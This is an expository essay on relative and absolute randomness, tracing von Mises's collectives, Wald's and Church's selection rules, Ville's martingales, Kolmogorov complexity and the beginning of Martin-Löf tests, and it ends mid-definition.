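# Relative and absolute randomness, and randomness as a modelling assumption

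## What it means to call data random

Randomness is the lack of pattern or predictability in events or data. Andrei Kolmogorov set out the axioms of probability theory in 1933, but the theory does not define a random sequence of data. Richard von Mises had proposed a definition in 1919, which started a continuing debate about whether "random" names a single property that a sequence has or lacks, or whether data are random only relative to something that a person chooses first.

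### The process and its product

Philosophers distinguish process randomness, which belongs to the mechanism that generates outcomes, from product randomness, which belongs to the resulting sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* illustrates the first without the second with a fair coin that lands heads on every toss. The process is random because heads and tails are equally likely on each toss, whatever happened before, but the sequence is perfectly orderly. An endless run of heads has probability zero, but it is still possible, and each head in it would have come about by chance. The same distinction applies to finite sequences. A fair coin has some chance of landing heads more than 700 times in 1,000 tosses, and a record that lopsided is no longer patternless.

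Product randomness can also occur without a random process. Someone who is sure that the minute of a person's birth is unrelated to family income can sample incomes by taking everybody whose birth minute ends in 7. This selection doesn't involve chance, but the sample should be as haphazard with respect to income as one drawn by lottery.

People disagree about how much weight the all-heads case deserves. Khrennikov (2014), in *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)*, reports a similar disagreement about the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. The physicist Anton Zeilinger commented that an intrinsically random experiment could in principle produce it. On von Mises's view, an experimenter who got such a record should start to doubt the experiment. Working scientists are usually closer to von Mises's position, if only because the record is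 all they have. They can't know beforehand whether chance is behind a new phenomenon, so they must judge from the data whether to look for a deterministic law or settle for a statistical one. The dispute over relative and absolute randomness is likewise about the sequence produced and what would make it random.

Statisticians have a standard assumption about the process that produces data, which is that the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Each observation has the same distribution, and none carries information about the others. Tosses of a fair coin are i.i.d., and so are tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. If a device tosses a fair coin once and repeats the result forever, its terms are identically distributed, because each is heads with probability 1/2, but they are not independent, because the first determines all the rest. I.i.d. is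 a claim about how the numbers were produced, so nobody can confirm it just by looking at a list of them.

### Strings, sequences and measure

If heads is recorded as 1 and tails as 0, a finite record of coin tosses is a string, and there are 2ⁿ strings of length n. There is no sharp boundary between random strings and the rest, since changing one digit of an irregular string leaves it looking just as irregular, yet enough such changes turn it into all 0s. Much of the theory therefore deals with infinite sequences x₁, x₂, x₃, …, which nobody can observe. According to *Roots of Randomness*, a study of von Mises's theory, von Mises used them only for their technical advantages, much as geometers use ideal lines.

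The limiting frequency of 1s in a sequence is the number that the proportion of 1s among the first n terms approaches as n grows. For 0101… it is 1/2. Some sequences have no limiting frequency. For example, in the sequence made of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the proportion of 1s keeps moving between values near 2/3 and values near 1/3. A limiting frequency also puts no constraint on any finite stretch of data, because replacing the first million terms leaves it unchanged.

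A measure assigns probabilities to sets of sequences. The fair-coin measure gives each string of n bits probability 2⁻ⁿ, meaning that the set of infinite sequences beginning with that string has measure 2⁻ⁿ. A set has measure zero if, for any positive number ε, there is a list of strings whose probabilities add up to less than ε and such that every sequence in the set begins with one of them. A set containing a single sequence has measure zero, because the sequence's first n terms form a string of probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than ε when n is large enough. A set has measure one if the set of sequences outside it has measure zero. Émile Borel showed in 1909 that the set of sequences with limiting frequency 1/2 has measure one, a form of the law of large numbers.

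Countably many sets of measure zero also have measure zero when combined. A collection is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. For any ε above zero, we can cover the first set with strings of total probability below ε/2, the second with strings below ε/4, the third below ε/8, and so on, which keeps the total below ε. This argument doesn't work for uncountable collections.

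A function is computable if some program, given any input, stops with the right answer. For example, a program can decide whether any given whole number is prime. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. Every program is a finite text, so all programs can be numbered, and there are only countably many computable functions. There are uncountably many infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, so most of them cannot be printed by any program.

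### What the axioms of probability leave out

Kolmogorov's axioms start from a set of possible outcomes and a family of its subsets, the events. Every event has a probability of at least 0, the whole set has probability 1, and the probability of a union of non-overlapping events is the sum of their probabilities. As Khrennikov remarks, this is a model of probability alone, with nothing in it about randomness. Three records of 20 tosses make the gap visible:

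01010101010101010101
01000110110000010100
10010011011000111011

The first sequence alternates between 0 and 1. The second and third are the opening digits of examples in Vitányi's *Randomness*. The second looks irregular, but it is the strings 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on, written end to end. The third came from flipping a quarter. Under the fair-coin measure, each of the three has probability 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576, and so does a run of 20 heads.

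Comparing classes of records instead of single records does not by itself show which strings are unusual, because every string belongs to some small class. Pierre-Simon Laplace made this comparison two centuries ago, arguing that regular records seem extraordinary because there are so few of them. Exactly one string of length 20 has 20 heads, while 184,756 have ten, so the probability of ten heads is about 0.18. But the alternating string also has ten heads, which puts it in the largest class, while the quarter's string has eleven. Sorting by some other feature will put the alternating string in a small class, and some feature will equally do so for the quarter's string, since one class contains only that string.

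Vitányi illustrates the difficulty with a story about a bet. A stranger offers to bet on a coin, which then lands heads a hundred times in a row. When challenged, the stranger answers that every sequence of a hundred tosses has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and one of them had to come up. The opponent could have placed a side bet in advance against a hundred heads, but it would have given no protection against 1010… or the binary digits of π. The opponent needs a list of suspicious regularities, fixed before the first toss, and the axioms of probability don't supply one.

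### No sequence is random in every respect

Von Mises described regularities with selection rules. A selection rule, also called a place selection, decides whether to keep the nth term of a sequence using only the number n and the earlier values x₁, …, xₙ₋₁. Formally, it is a sequence of functions f₁, f₂(x₁), f₃(x₁, x₂), …, each with value 1 for "keep" or 0 for "skip". "Keep the prime-numbered places" is a selection rule. So is "keep each term that follows nine 1s in a row", which, if 1 stands for heads, is the system of a gambler who thinks that tails must be due. The selected places are the tosses on which the gambler bets. If the sequence is random, the limiting frequency of 1s among the selected terms should be the same as in the whole sequence. Von Mises called a sequence a collective if it meets this condition for every admitted rule. The alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … fails the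 condition because keeping only the odd-numbered places lowers the frequency of 1s from 1/2 to 0.

The mathematician Erich Kamke objected that no interesting sequence can qualify as random if its frequency of 1s must stay the same under every possible selection rule. Take any sequence x with infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, and let n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … be the places where x has a 1. "Keep places n₁, n₂, n₃, …" is a rule that depends only on the place number, so it satisfies the formal definition, and it selects 1111…, where the frequency of 1s is 1. Keeping the places where x has a 0 gives a frequency of 0. The original frequency can't equal both, so the only sequences that meet this requirement are those that are constant from some place on, which are clearly not random.

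Von Mises dismissed the argument, and *Roots of Randomness* defends his answer. Compiling the list of places where x has a 1 uses the outcomes directly, which the definition forbids. Kamke was reasoning as a set theorist, for whom all increasing lists of numbers, including this one, exist before anybody looks at x. For von Mises, a collective was a new kind of object, like the results of a die that someone is still throwing, and no list of its 1s was available beforehand. Khrennikov has a related doubt, which is that Kamke showed that a rule exists without giving a procedure that a player could follow.

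Von Mises's answer seems right as a remark about gamblers, but it makes the admissibility of a list of places depend on how somebody came by it, which nobody can determine by inspecting the list and the sequence. For example, the rule "toss a second coin, and keep the nth term if the second coin's nth toss is heads" counts as a legitimate selection. If the second coin happened to agree with the first throughout, the rule would pick out exactly the 1s without anyone having looked at the first coin's results. A definition that refers only to sequences and rules has to specify which rules count. The *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) report that later work by Abraham Wald and others found von Mises's definition to be sound only once someone has fixed a countable set of rules.

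The same obstacle appears without any selection rules. Randomness cannot be defined as having every property that a sequence of fair tosses has with probability one, because no sequence has them all. For any fixed sequence x, a sequence of fair tosses differs from x with probability one, since x alone has measure zero, but x does not differ from itself. The intersection of all sets of measure one is therefore empty.

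Both proofs construct the test from the sequence being tested. The problem disappears if a countable collection of tests is fixed first. Each test rejects a set of measure zero, and countably many such sets together have measure zero, so almost every sequence passes all the tests. Selection rules are one kind of test. For any single rule that keeps infinitely many places, the sequences whose kept terms do not have limiting frequency 1/2 form a set of measure zero.

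### Absolute and relative randomness

Every usable definition of a random sequence must limit the tests that the sequence has to pass, and there are two ways to set the limit. Absolute randomness is meant to use a single limit for all problems, which leaves the user nothing to choose. The usual candidate is computability. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that under Per Martin-Löf's 1966 definition, a random sequence is one that passes all computable tests, as opposed to all tests. Relative randomness is randomness with respect to something that the user names in advance for each problem, such as a set of selection rules, a body of knowledge or a class of tests. For example, an insurer needs the frequency of claims to be the same in every group that pays the same premium, but has no reason to test whether it is also the same among prime-numbered customers.

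Terwijn (2015), in *The Mathematical Foundations of Randomness*, holds that no absolute notion of randomness can exist and that one must always specify what an object is random with respect to. The two proofs above confirm this if "absolute" means passing every test there is. Defenders of a universal definition want something weaker, a limit that is the same for everybody. Whether computability should be that limit is a further question.

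Choosing the rules in advance matters just as much, because anyone can find rules that a finished record passes. For example, the sequence 0101… keeps its frequency of 1/2 under the rule "keep places 1 and 2, skip 3 and 4, keep 5 and 6, and so on", but calling it random on that ground would be meaningless.

Randomness can be defined with respect to selection rules, which is the oldest approach, or with respect to a probability measure. *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) uses the phrase "random relative to P", where P is the probability measure that determines which sets count as negligible. A sequence in which two thirds of the terms are 1s is not random for a fair coin, though it may be for a biased one. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) contains a more surprising example, a device that tosses a fair coin once and copies the result forever. The only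 possible records are all 1s and all 0s, and both are random relative to the measure that gives each probability 1/2.

Randomness can also be relative to what someone knows. For the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a sequence of 0s and 1s is strictly random only when the available evidence gives no cogent reason to guess one digit over the other at an unexamined position. *Rethinking how randomness is taught in K-12 statistics subjects* (2026) states that an outcome is no longer random to an observer who can predict it perfectly, though it may still be random to someone else. For example, a shuffled deck is random to the players but not to a dealer who has seen the order of the cards.

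Computing power is different from knowledge, because two people with the same information may differ in what they can work out from it. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string. Suppose both people know the program but not the seed. If the seed has 20 bits, a laptop can try all 1,048,576 possibilities and, after seeing enough of the output, predict the rest. If it has 256 bits, no existing computer could try them all, and the output may be random for every practical purpose. But *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* notes that a fixed generator with a finite seed can never produce a sequence that is random by Martin-Löf's definition for the fair-coin measure, however well its finite outputs do in tests.

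## Randomness relative to chosen selection rules

Von Mises wanted probability theory to be a science of observable things, as mechanics is. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* (1941), he says its only aim is to describe mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance or some attribute that occurs in a large population. For him, a probability was a frequency in a collective, so an event has no probability until someone specifies the collective. *Random Sequences* (van Lambalgen, 1987) gives the example of a woman's death at 40. Death at 40 has one frequency among female heavy smokers and another among drivers of sports cars, and neither is the probability of this woman's death as such.

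### The two conditions on a collective

Let x₁, x₂, x₃, … be a sequence of 0s and 1s. The first condition is that the limiting frequency of 1s exists:

(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)/N → p as N → ∞.

The second condition is that selection leaves this limit unchanged. Let y₁, y₂, y₃, … be the terms that an admitted selection rule keeps. If there are infinitely many of them, then

(y₁ + y₂ + … + y_M)/M → p as M → ∞, with the same p.

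Both conditions idealise the experience of gamblers. Frequencies settle down over long runs of play, and nobody has found a system for choosing when to bet that improves the odds. Von Mises called the second fact the principle of the excluded gambling system and compared it to the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion machines. He did not try to explain either fact about gambling.

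With the second condition, von Mises could also derive the textbook calculation for two heads in a row, 1/2 times 1/2, from the properties of a collective. We can divide the record of a fair coin into pairs (x₁, x₂), (x₃, x₄), .... The rule "keep the odd places" selects the first member of each pair, so half the pairs begin with 1. The rule "keep an even place if the term before it is 1" selects the second members of exactly those pairs, so half of them also end with 1. A quarter of all pairs are therefore 11.

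Conversely, van Lambalgen shows that if people interpret probabilities as limiting frequencies and multiply them to get 1/4 for each of the four possible pairs, they have already assumed that the sequence keeps its frequency under these rules. They make this assumption even if they have never heard of collectives.

*On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, by Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, gives a slightly longer example from von Mises. He cuts a collective into groups of three and replaces each group with its majority digit. If the original frequency of 1s is p, the new one is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), so a frequency of 0.6 becomes 0.648. Five selection rules are enough for this calculation. One selects the first place in each group, and two select the second place, one after a 0 and the other after a 1. The third digit affects the majority only when the first two differ, so the last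 two rules select the third place after 01 and after 10.

### Rules chosen for the problem

Each problem thus has its own list of selection rules. In 1919 von Mises had excluded only selections that use the outcomes being selected, and critics such as Kamke took him to be admitting every rule that exists. His later account, which van Lambalgen quotes, treats the second condition as an agreement to assume that when a particular problem calls for a selection from a collective, the selection doesn't change the limiting frequencies. Von Mises added that no problem involves more than a few selections, so one could always manage with randomness restricted to those few.

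The agreement comes before the data, and the data can show that it was a mistake. If a calculation based on an assumed invariance gives a quarter as the proportion of pairs that are 11, but the observed proportion settles at a different value, the sequence did not have that invariance.

The sequence 0101… has 0s at the odd places and 1s at the even places, so the limiting frequency of 1s is 1/2. The rule "keep every third place" selects places 3, 6, 9, 12, …, which are alternately odd and even. The selected terms are again 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and the frequency of 1s is still 1/2. The rule "keep every even place" selects 1, 1, 1, …, where the frequency of 1s is 1. The sequence is therefore random relative to the first rule but not the second.

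Suppose two machines take turns filling bottles on a conveyor belt, and the digits record which machine filled each bottle. An inspector who tests every third bottle will check both machines equally often, so for that purpose the order works as well as a random one. An inspector who tests every second bottle will only check bottles from one machine. Whether the alternation matters therefore depends on the inspection plan, which each inspector can write down before seeing any bottles.

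The first inspector has learned very little about the sequence, though. Randomness relative to "every third place" does not imply that a quarter of the pairs are 11, and in 0101… none are. Randomness relative to a list of rules justifies only the calculations that use rules on that list.

Van Lambalgen doubts that this is a complete account of randomness. A coin's record is the same whichever calculation a statistician chooses to do. If all the usual calculations work for coins, then the record must be invariant under many selection rules at once. Agreeing on rules for each problem is enough to compute probabilities, but it doesn't explain why the computations keep succeeding. The objection is fair, so it matters how many rules a single sequence can satisfy.

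### Wald's theorem

In February 1935 the philosopher Karl Popper spoke about collectives at Karl Menger's mathematical seminar in Vienna. Popper, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and the mathematician Arthur Copeland had separately made equivalent proposals, which allowed only selection rules based on a fixed string, such as "keep each term that comes right after 001". It is easy to write down a sequence that keeps its frequency under all of these rules, for example by joining the strings 0, 1, 00, 01 and so on end to end. Von Mises was unhappy with the proposal because he did not think that such a predictable sequence could be random.

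Abraham Wald, who was at the seminar, responded immediately with a more general idea. In 1936 he announced the theorem that, for any countable set of selection rules and any p strictly between 0 and 1, uncountably many sequences have limiting frequency p both as a whole and in every infinite subsequence that a rule in the set selects.

Such sequences exist because each rule excludes only a set of measure zero. Wald also gave a construction, which Bienvenu and colleagues explain for a finite list of rules and p = 1/2. Go through the places in order. The earlier digits determine which rules would keep the next place. Count how many earlier places had exactly the same combination of rules, then write 1 if that number is even and 0 if it is odd. With the two rules E, "keep every even place", and F, "keep each term that follows a 1", the construction begins like this:

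| Place | Rules that keep it | Earlier places with the same combination | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | E and F | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | F | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | E and F | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | neither | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | E | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | F | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | E | 1 | 0 |

After that, the block 11100100 repeats forever. Among the places marked with the same combination of rules, the digits alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Rule E selects the places marked "E" and those marked "E and F", so the frequency of 1s among the terms it selects is 1/2, and the same holds for F. For an infinite list of rules, Wald introduced them one at a time, far enough apart that the disruption doesn't affect the limits.

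A sequence that repeats every eight digits is a poor model of coin tosses, and the rule "keep every eighth place" would exclude it. But the theorem still applies when that rule is added to the list, as it does to any countable list. Von Mises was content with this. Wald observed that a system of logic has only countably many formulas, so it can express only countably many rules. He didn't expect an application to need more than a finite number.

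### Church's proposal

Wald left the set of rules open. In 1940 Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, proposed a fixed set. In *On the Concept of a Random Sequence*, he argues that an arbitrary mathematical function is too broad a representation of a gambling system. A player trying to beat a roulette wheel can't use a function that is known to exist but that nobody has defined. Even a definition is useless unless the player can calculate from it whether to bet on the next spin. Church thought scientists were in the same position, since they can predict a phenomenon only with functions whose values they can calculate.

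Church therefore allowed only the computable selection rules, and all of them. Alan Turing had recently proved that his own definition of computability was equivalent to Church's, so the class was precise. It is also countable, so random sequences in this sense exist by Wald's theorem. No program can print such a sequence, because a computable rule could run the same program and select only the places where it prints a 1. Church acknowledged the drawback that elementary questions about tossing coins would now depend on sequences that nobody can construct.

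The search for a single fixed class of tests began with this step. Wald had also considered admitting all the rules definable in a chosen system of symbolic logic, but Church objected that this would be arbitrary because it depended on the system. Computability did not seem to require any such choice. But Church also recommended studying a weaker definition that admits only primitive recursive rules, roughly those that a program can compute using loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Sequences that are random in that sense can be constructed. In the 1960s Kolmogorov and Donald Loveland widened the class to include rules that examine the terms out of order. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, report that strictly fewer sequences are random under this wider class.

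The roulette argument does not justify choosing any one of these classes over the others. The wider class includes rules that look at the tenth spin before betting on the third, which no player can do. Church's class includes rules that take a century to decide on each bet, and no player could use those either.

Church's class of computable rules is also too small for some ordinary problems. Suppose one coin produces a sequence that is random in Church's sense, with frequency 1/2, and a second coin copies every toss. Each record keeps its frequency under every computable rule, yet both coins show heads together half the time instead of a quarter. To multiply the two probabilities, one must assume that the first record also keeps its frequency under the rule "keep a toss when the second coin shows heads", which is not computable. One could instead require the sequence of pairs to be random,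 but then one must decide which records to pair and what frequencies to expect. Van Lambalgen concludes that physical independence between whatever produces the sequence and whatever determines the selection is fundamental. As far as anyone knows, a coin is independent of computable rules, and also of many things that nobody can compute.

### Ville's theorem

The French mathematician Jean Ville also attended Menger's seminar. He had learned probability in Paris, where the usual view was that the theory connects to the world through predictions with a probability of one or close to it. The convergence of frequencies is one of many such predictions, and Ville asked whether collectives satisfy the others.

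Ville proved in his 1939 book that the answer is no. For any countable set of selection rules, there is a sequence in which the limiting frequency of 1s is 1/2, both overall and in every infinite subsequence the rules select, but at least half of the digits are 1s however far one counts.

As Bienvenu and colleagues point out, Wald's own construction already has this property. In the table above, the digits for each combination of rules alternate, starting with 1, so the number of 1s in each combination is always equal to the number of 0s or one greater. The 1s therefore never fall behind the 0s in the whole sequence. The running frequencies of 1s in 11100100 are 1, 1, 1, 3/4, 3/5, 2/3, 4/7 and 1/2.

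Such a sequence breaks the law of the iterated logarithm, which Aleksandr Khinchin proved in 1924. Let Sₙ be the number of 1s in n tosses of a fair coin. With probability one,

lim sup (Sₙ − n/2)/√((n/2) ln ln n) = 1 and lim inf (Sₙ − n/2)/√((n/2) ln ln n) = −1.

Here lim sup means the largest number that the ratio approaches again and again, and lim inf means the smallest. The count of 1s must swing to both sides of n/2, and the swings get larger. After a million tosses the square root is about 1,146, so swings of this size change the frequency by only about 0.001, and the frequency can still converge to 1/2. But it must drop below 1/2 infinitely often. Ville's sequence belongs to a set of measure zero that no countable list of selection rules can exclude, at least if the rules test only for limiting frequencies.

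### Martingales

Von Mises's gambler can choose when to bet but not how much. Ville let the stake vary. He defined a martingale as a function m that gives the gambler's capital m(x) after each string of outcomes x. In the version relevant here, it starts at 1, is never negative, and satisfies

m(x) = (m(x0) + m(x1))/2,

where x0 and x1 are the string x followed by a 0 or a 1. This equation expresses fair odds. Staking an amount s on 1 leads to m(x) + s or m(x) − s, and the average of the two is m(x).

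A simple martingale wins on Ville's sequence. The gambler starts with one unit, bets one unit on 1 at every toss, and stops if the money runs out. After n tosses, the capital is one plus the number of 1s minus the number of 0s. Since the 0s never outnumber the 1s, the money never runs out.

If Ville's list contains all the computable rules, the winnings also have no upper limit. If they had one, there would be a largest lead M that occurs infinitely often, and from some point on the lead would never exceed M. Every later toss made when the lead is M would then have to be a 0. But the rule "keep the next term whenever the lead is M" is computable, and from that point on it would select only 0s, so the selected terms would not have the required frequency of 1/2. The profit per toss still tends to zero, because the frequency of 1s in the whole sequence tends to 1/2, so a strategy can win without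 limit even when the frequencies are correct.

Ville proved that for every set of measure zero, some martingale has unbounded capital on every sequence in the set. The proof starts with finite strings. If a set E contains a fraction ε of all strings of length N, a gambler who starts with capital 1 can finish with 1/ε whenever the outcome is in E. The gambler bets so that the capital after each string x is the fraction of x's continuations to length N that lie in E, divided by ε. This is a martingale because the fraction after x is the average of the fractions after x0 and x1. For example, the 1s never fall behind the 0s in about 8 per cent of strings of length 100, so a gambler can multiply the capital by about 12.5 whenever that happens.

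A gambler can guard against several sets at once by dividing the starting capital among several strategies, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on. The total capital is unbounded whenever the capital of any one strategy is. A single martingale can therefore exclude every sequence that a countable list of selection rules excludes, and one-sided sequences as well. The excluded sequences together have probability zero under the fair-coin measure, because the capital of any martingale stays bounded with probability one.

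Ville's definition makes a sequence random relative to a martingale named in advance, so the user still has to choose the martingale. No sequence is random relative to every martingale, because for any sequence there is a martingale that wins by always staking everything on the digit that comes next. According to van Lambalgen, Ville regarded any choice as arbitrary and ended his book on a note of resignation.

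### The replies of von Mises and Wald

Ville's supervisor, Maurice Fréchet, presented the objection at a conference in Geneva in October 1937, as part of a general case for Kolmogorov's axioms. Von Mises was not there, but he replied in the proceedings that he accepted the theorem and did not consider it an objection, and he admitted that he didn't understand Ville's theory of martingales. Wald protested that people who had criticised collectives for excluding some sequences were now complaining that they did not exclude enough. He questioned whether every property of infinite sequences deserves the same standing as the convergence of frequencies. Von Mises and Wald both judged the theory by its applications, in which every record is finite.

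To meet the demand, Wald also proposed a stronger definition. He called a selection rule singular if the sequences from which it selects infinitely many terms form a set of measure zero. One such rule is "Keep the next term as long as the 0s have never outnumbered the 1s". It selects every term of Ville's sequence, and the frequency among them is 1/2, so the sequence passes the ordinary test. The stronger definition requires every singular rule on the list to select only finitely many terms, which excludes Ville's sequence. Fréchet admired the idea but thought that it spoiled the simplicity of the theory. Bienvenu and colleagues add that it could make frequencies irrelevant, since a single singular rule could enforce all the desired properties, including those of frequency.

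Von Mises and Wald had a good answer for predictions that anyone can check. Suppose a statistician wants the probability that the 1s never fall behind the 0s in a block of 100 tosses, restarting the count for each block. A collective gives the right value, about 0.08, if the list of selection rules includes 2,550 rules, one for each place in the block and each lead that the 1s can have just before it. Ville's theorem still applies with these rules on the list. In his sequence, the 1s then never fall behind when counted from the first term onward, but when the sequence is cut into blocks of 100, they never fall behind in about 8 per cent of the blocks, as expected. Van Lambalgen notes that a version of the law of the iterated logarithm for finite sequences can also be derived from von Mises's conditions.

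*A unified interpretation of probability* (Vervoort, 2026) defends a frequency theory that does not use infinite sequences. It treats a probability as a frequency measured to some precision, and longer runs can make the measurement as precise as anyone needs. Ville's objection does not apply to such a theory because it concerns infinite sequences.

The reply is weaker on gambling. Van Lambalgen concedes that selection rules do not capture every gambling strategy but considers this harmless, because von Mises meant his conditions to make the laws of probability derivable, not to define an unbeatable sequence. But von Mises justified the second condition by the failure of gambling systems, and betting one unit on heads every time is an ordinary gambling system. His own evidence therefore supports a stronger condition than the one he stated. He could still say that no calculation about finite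 records needs the stronger condition.

Van Lambalgen's story of a corrupt casino illustrates that a stronger condition would not always help in practice either. The house wins on heads and issues a new coin every day. Each coin favours heads, but the bias shrinks towards zero over time. A state inspector tosses the current coin once a day and checks whether the record is random in Church's sense, which it very probably is. If the inspector adopts Martin-Löf's stricter definition, the record will very probably fail, but the house can then make the bias shrink faster, so that the new record very probably passes. The customers keep losing because they bet on many tosses of the same biased coin each day. To protect them, the inspector needs to toss a single day's coin many times, and no stricter test of the daily record can replace those tosses.

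## Randomness as a single property defined by computation

Von Mises and Wald were content to choose selection rules for each problem before looking at the data. But people often notice a suspicious pattern only afterwards. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, gives two examples. In one, people learn that a lottery director's son has won the main prize ten years in a row. In the other, a ruling party wins successive elections with 99.3, 99.1, 99.4, 99.1 and 99.5 per cent of the vote, and the last digits keep matching the digits of π. A standard list of tests would probably not have included either pattern. Nobody could have agreed on a list before the events that geologists and cosmologists study.

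Kolmogorov's solution, from the 1960s, was to test for every regularity that has a simple description. Suppose a regularity takes 50 bits to describe, and only 2⁶⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000 have it. We can then specify any of these strings by describing the regularity and giving the string's position in a list of the strings that have it, which takes about 650 bits instead of 1,000. Every string with a simple and rare regularity therefore has a short description, so one test, whether a string has a short description, can replace all the others.

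### Kolmogorov complexity

The length of a string's description depends on the decoder, the program that turns the description into the string. In a simple example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the decoder reads the description in blocks of four digits. The first digit of each block is the one to print, and the other three are a binary number that gives how many times to print it. The block 1101 prints five 1s, and 11111111 prints fourteen. This decoder allows short descriptions of long runs, but of almost nothing else. It needs an 80-digit description to print the 20 digits of 0101…, while a decoder with an instruction for repeating a pair would need only a few digits.

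No decoder is best for every string, because for any string x somebody can write a decoder that prints x when the description is just "1". But Kolmogorov found that some decoders are almost as good as any other. A universal machine is one that can imitate every decoder. Its input consists of a code for the decoder followed by a description for that decoder to read. If U is a fixed universal machine, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

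C(x) = the length of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x.

A string of 10,000 1s has low complexity because a program to print it needs only a short instruction and the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits. The first million digits of π also have low complexity. C(x) is never much greater than the length of x, because a program can always contain x in full.

The invariance theorem is that the choice of universal machine makes only a limited difference. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

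|C_U(x) − C_V(x)| ≤ c.

To prove this, let a be the length of the code that makes U imitate V. Putting this code in front of any program for V gives a program for U with the same output, so C_U(x) ≤ C_V(x) + a. Likewise, C_V(x) ≤ C_U(x) + b, where b is the length of the code that makes V imitate U. The constant c is the larger of a and b, neither of which depends on x. If c is 5,000, the complexities of a billion-digit string on the two machines differ by at most 5,000 bits, but this bound is too loose to be useful for a 20-digit string.

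Vitányi concludes that complexity is an objective attribute of the string alone. He adds that the theorem depends on requiring decoders to be programs. If any mathematical function could serve as a decoder, none would be close to optimal for all strings.

### Most strings are incompressible

There are not enough short programs to go round. To compress a string of length n by more than 10 bits, we need a program of at most n − 11 bits. The number of such programs is at most

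1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1.

There are 2ⁿ strings of length n but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits. Each program prints at most one string, so for every n at least one string cannot be compressed at all. By the same counting, fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of length n can be compressed by more than 10 bits, and fewer than 1 in 1,048,576 by more than 20.

Vitányi's gambler can use this count to set the side bet needed against the stranger with the suspicious coin. Before the first toss, the gambler bets at odds of 1,023 to 1 that the record will be compressible by more than 10 bits. If the coin is fair, these odds slightly favour the stranger, who has no reason to object. If the record follows a simple pattern, the gambler wins by showing a short program that prints it, even without having thought of the pattern beforehand. The record must be long, though, because the fixed part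 of the program could take up all the bits that the pattern saves on a hundred tosses.

A short program is also evidence that something other than chance produced the record. Laplace imagined finding letters on a table that spell "Constantinople". This arrangement is as likely as any other to arise by chance, but it is far more likely to be somebody's work. Vitányi puts numbers on this comparison. Suppose a record of 1,000 binary digits has a program of 100 bits. A fair coin produces the record with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A computer that gets its program from coin tosses produces it with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is 2⁹⁰⁰ times greater.

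### Randomness deficiency

If P is a measure that gives the string x probability P(x), the randomness deficiency of x relative to P is

−log₂ P(x) − C(x).

The first term is the number of bits it should take to describe x if x is a typical outcome of P. For the fair-coin measure, this is n, the length of x, so the deficiency is n − C(x).

A record of 1,000 tosses with 900 heads and no other regularity is one of about 2⁴⁶⁴ strings with that many heads. A program can therefore identify it by its number in a list of those strings, plus a few bits to specify the list. Relative to the fair-coin measure, the deficiency is about 530 bits. Relative to the measure for a coin with a 90% chance of heads, −log₂ P(x) is about 469, so the deficiency is close to zero.

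Even perfect balance is a regularity. Only one string in about 1,250 of length 1,000,000 has exactly 500,000 heads, so a string that does is compressible by about 10 bits, apart from the fixed cost of saying so. At the same time, a string with a small deficiency can't be far from balance. Vitányi proves that if the deficiency relative to the fair coin is less than d, the number of 1s differs from n/2 by less than

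√((d + c) n ln 2),

where c is a constant that depends on the machine. If d + c is 20, a record of a million tosses has between 496,277 and 503,723 heads. Von Mises assumed that frequencies settle down, but here it follows from incompressibility, and with a definite margin for a record of definite length.

Kolmogorov insisted on finite strings because limiting frequencies do nothing to justify applying probability to practical problems, where "we always have to deal with a finite number of trials". In 1963 he had tried a finite version of von Mises's theory. The user chooses a finite list of selection rules, a minimum length m and a tolerance ε. A string is random if, for some p, every rule that keeps at least m of its terms gives a frequency within ε of p. Kolmogorov proved that such strings exist for every p and every length from m upwards, provided that the number of rules is at most

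½ e^(2mε²(1 − ε)).

For m = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this allows about 2 × 10²⁰ rules, but the user still had to choose them. Two years later, Kolmogorov published his definition of complexity, which does not require a list of rules.

Complexity does not sharply separate random finite strings from the rest, so a yes-or-no answer requires a threshold, such as a deficiency of 10 bits. Choosing this threshold is like choosing a significance level in statistics, and it is a much smaller choice than deciding which patterns to look for.

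### Martin-Löf tests

Kolmogorov proposed calling an infinite sequence random if the deficiency of its opening strings never exceeds some constant. No sequence meets this condition, because a program's length provides information in addition to its digits. For example, the quarter's record from the first section begins 10010011011. Its first three digits, 100, are number 11 in the list 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Someone who has only the last eight of the record's first eleven digits can recover the missing three by counting the eight and finding the string in the list whose number exceeds its length by eight. The only such string is 100, which is number 11 and has length 3. The same method works on longer and longer openings of any sequence, and the number of digits it saves grows without limit.

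Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish mathematician who visited Kolmogorov in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, found a definition that avoids this problem. It starts from significance tests. A Martin-Löf test for the fair-coin measure is a program that produces a list of strings for each k = 1, 2, 3, …, and the lists may go on forever. Let U_k be the set of infinite sequences that begin with a string on the kth list. There are two conditions:

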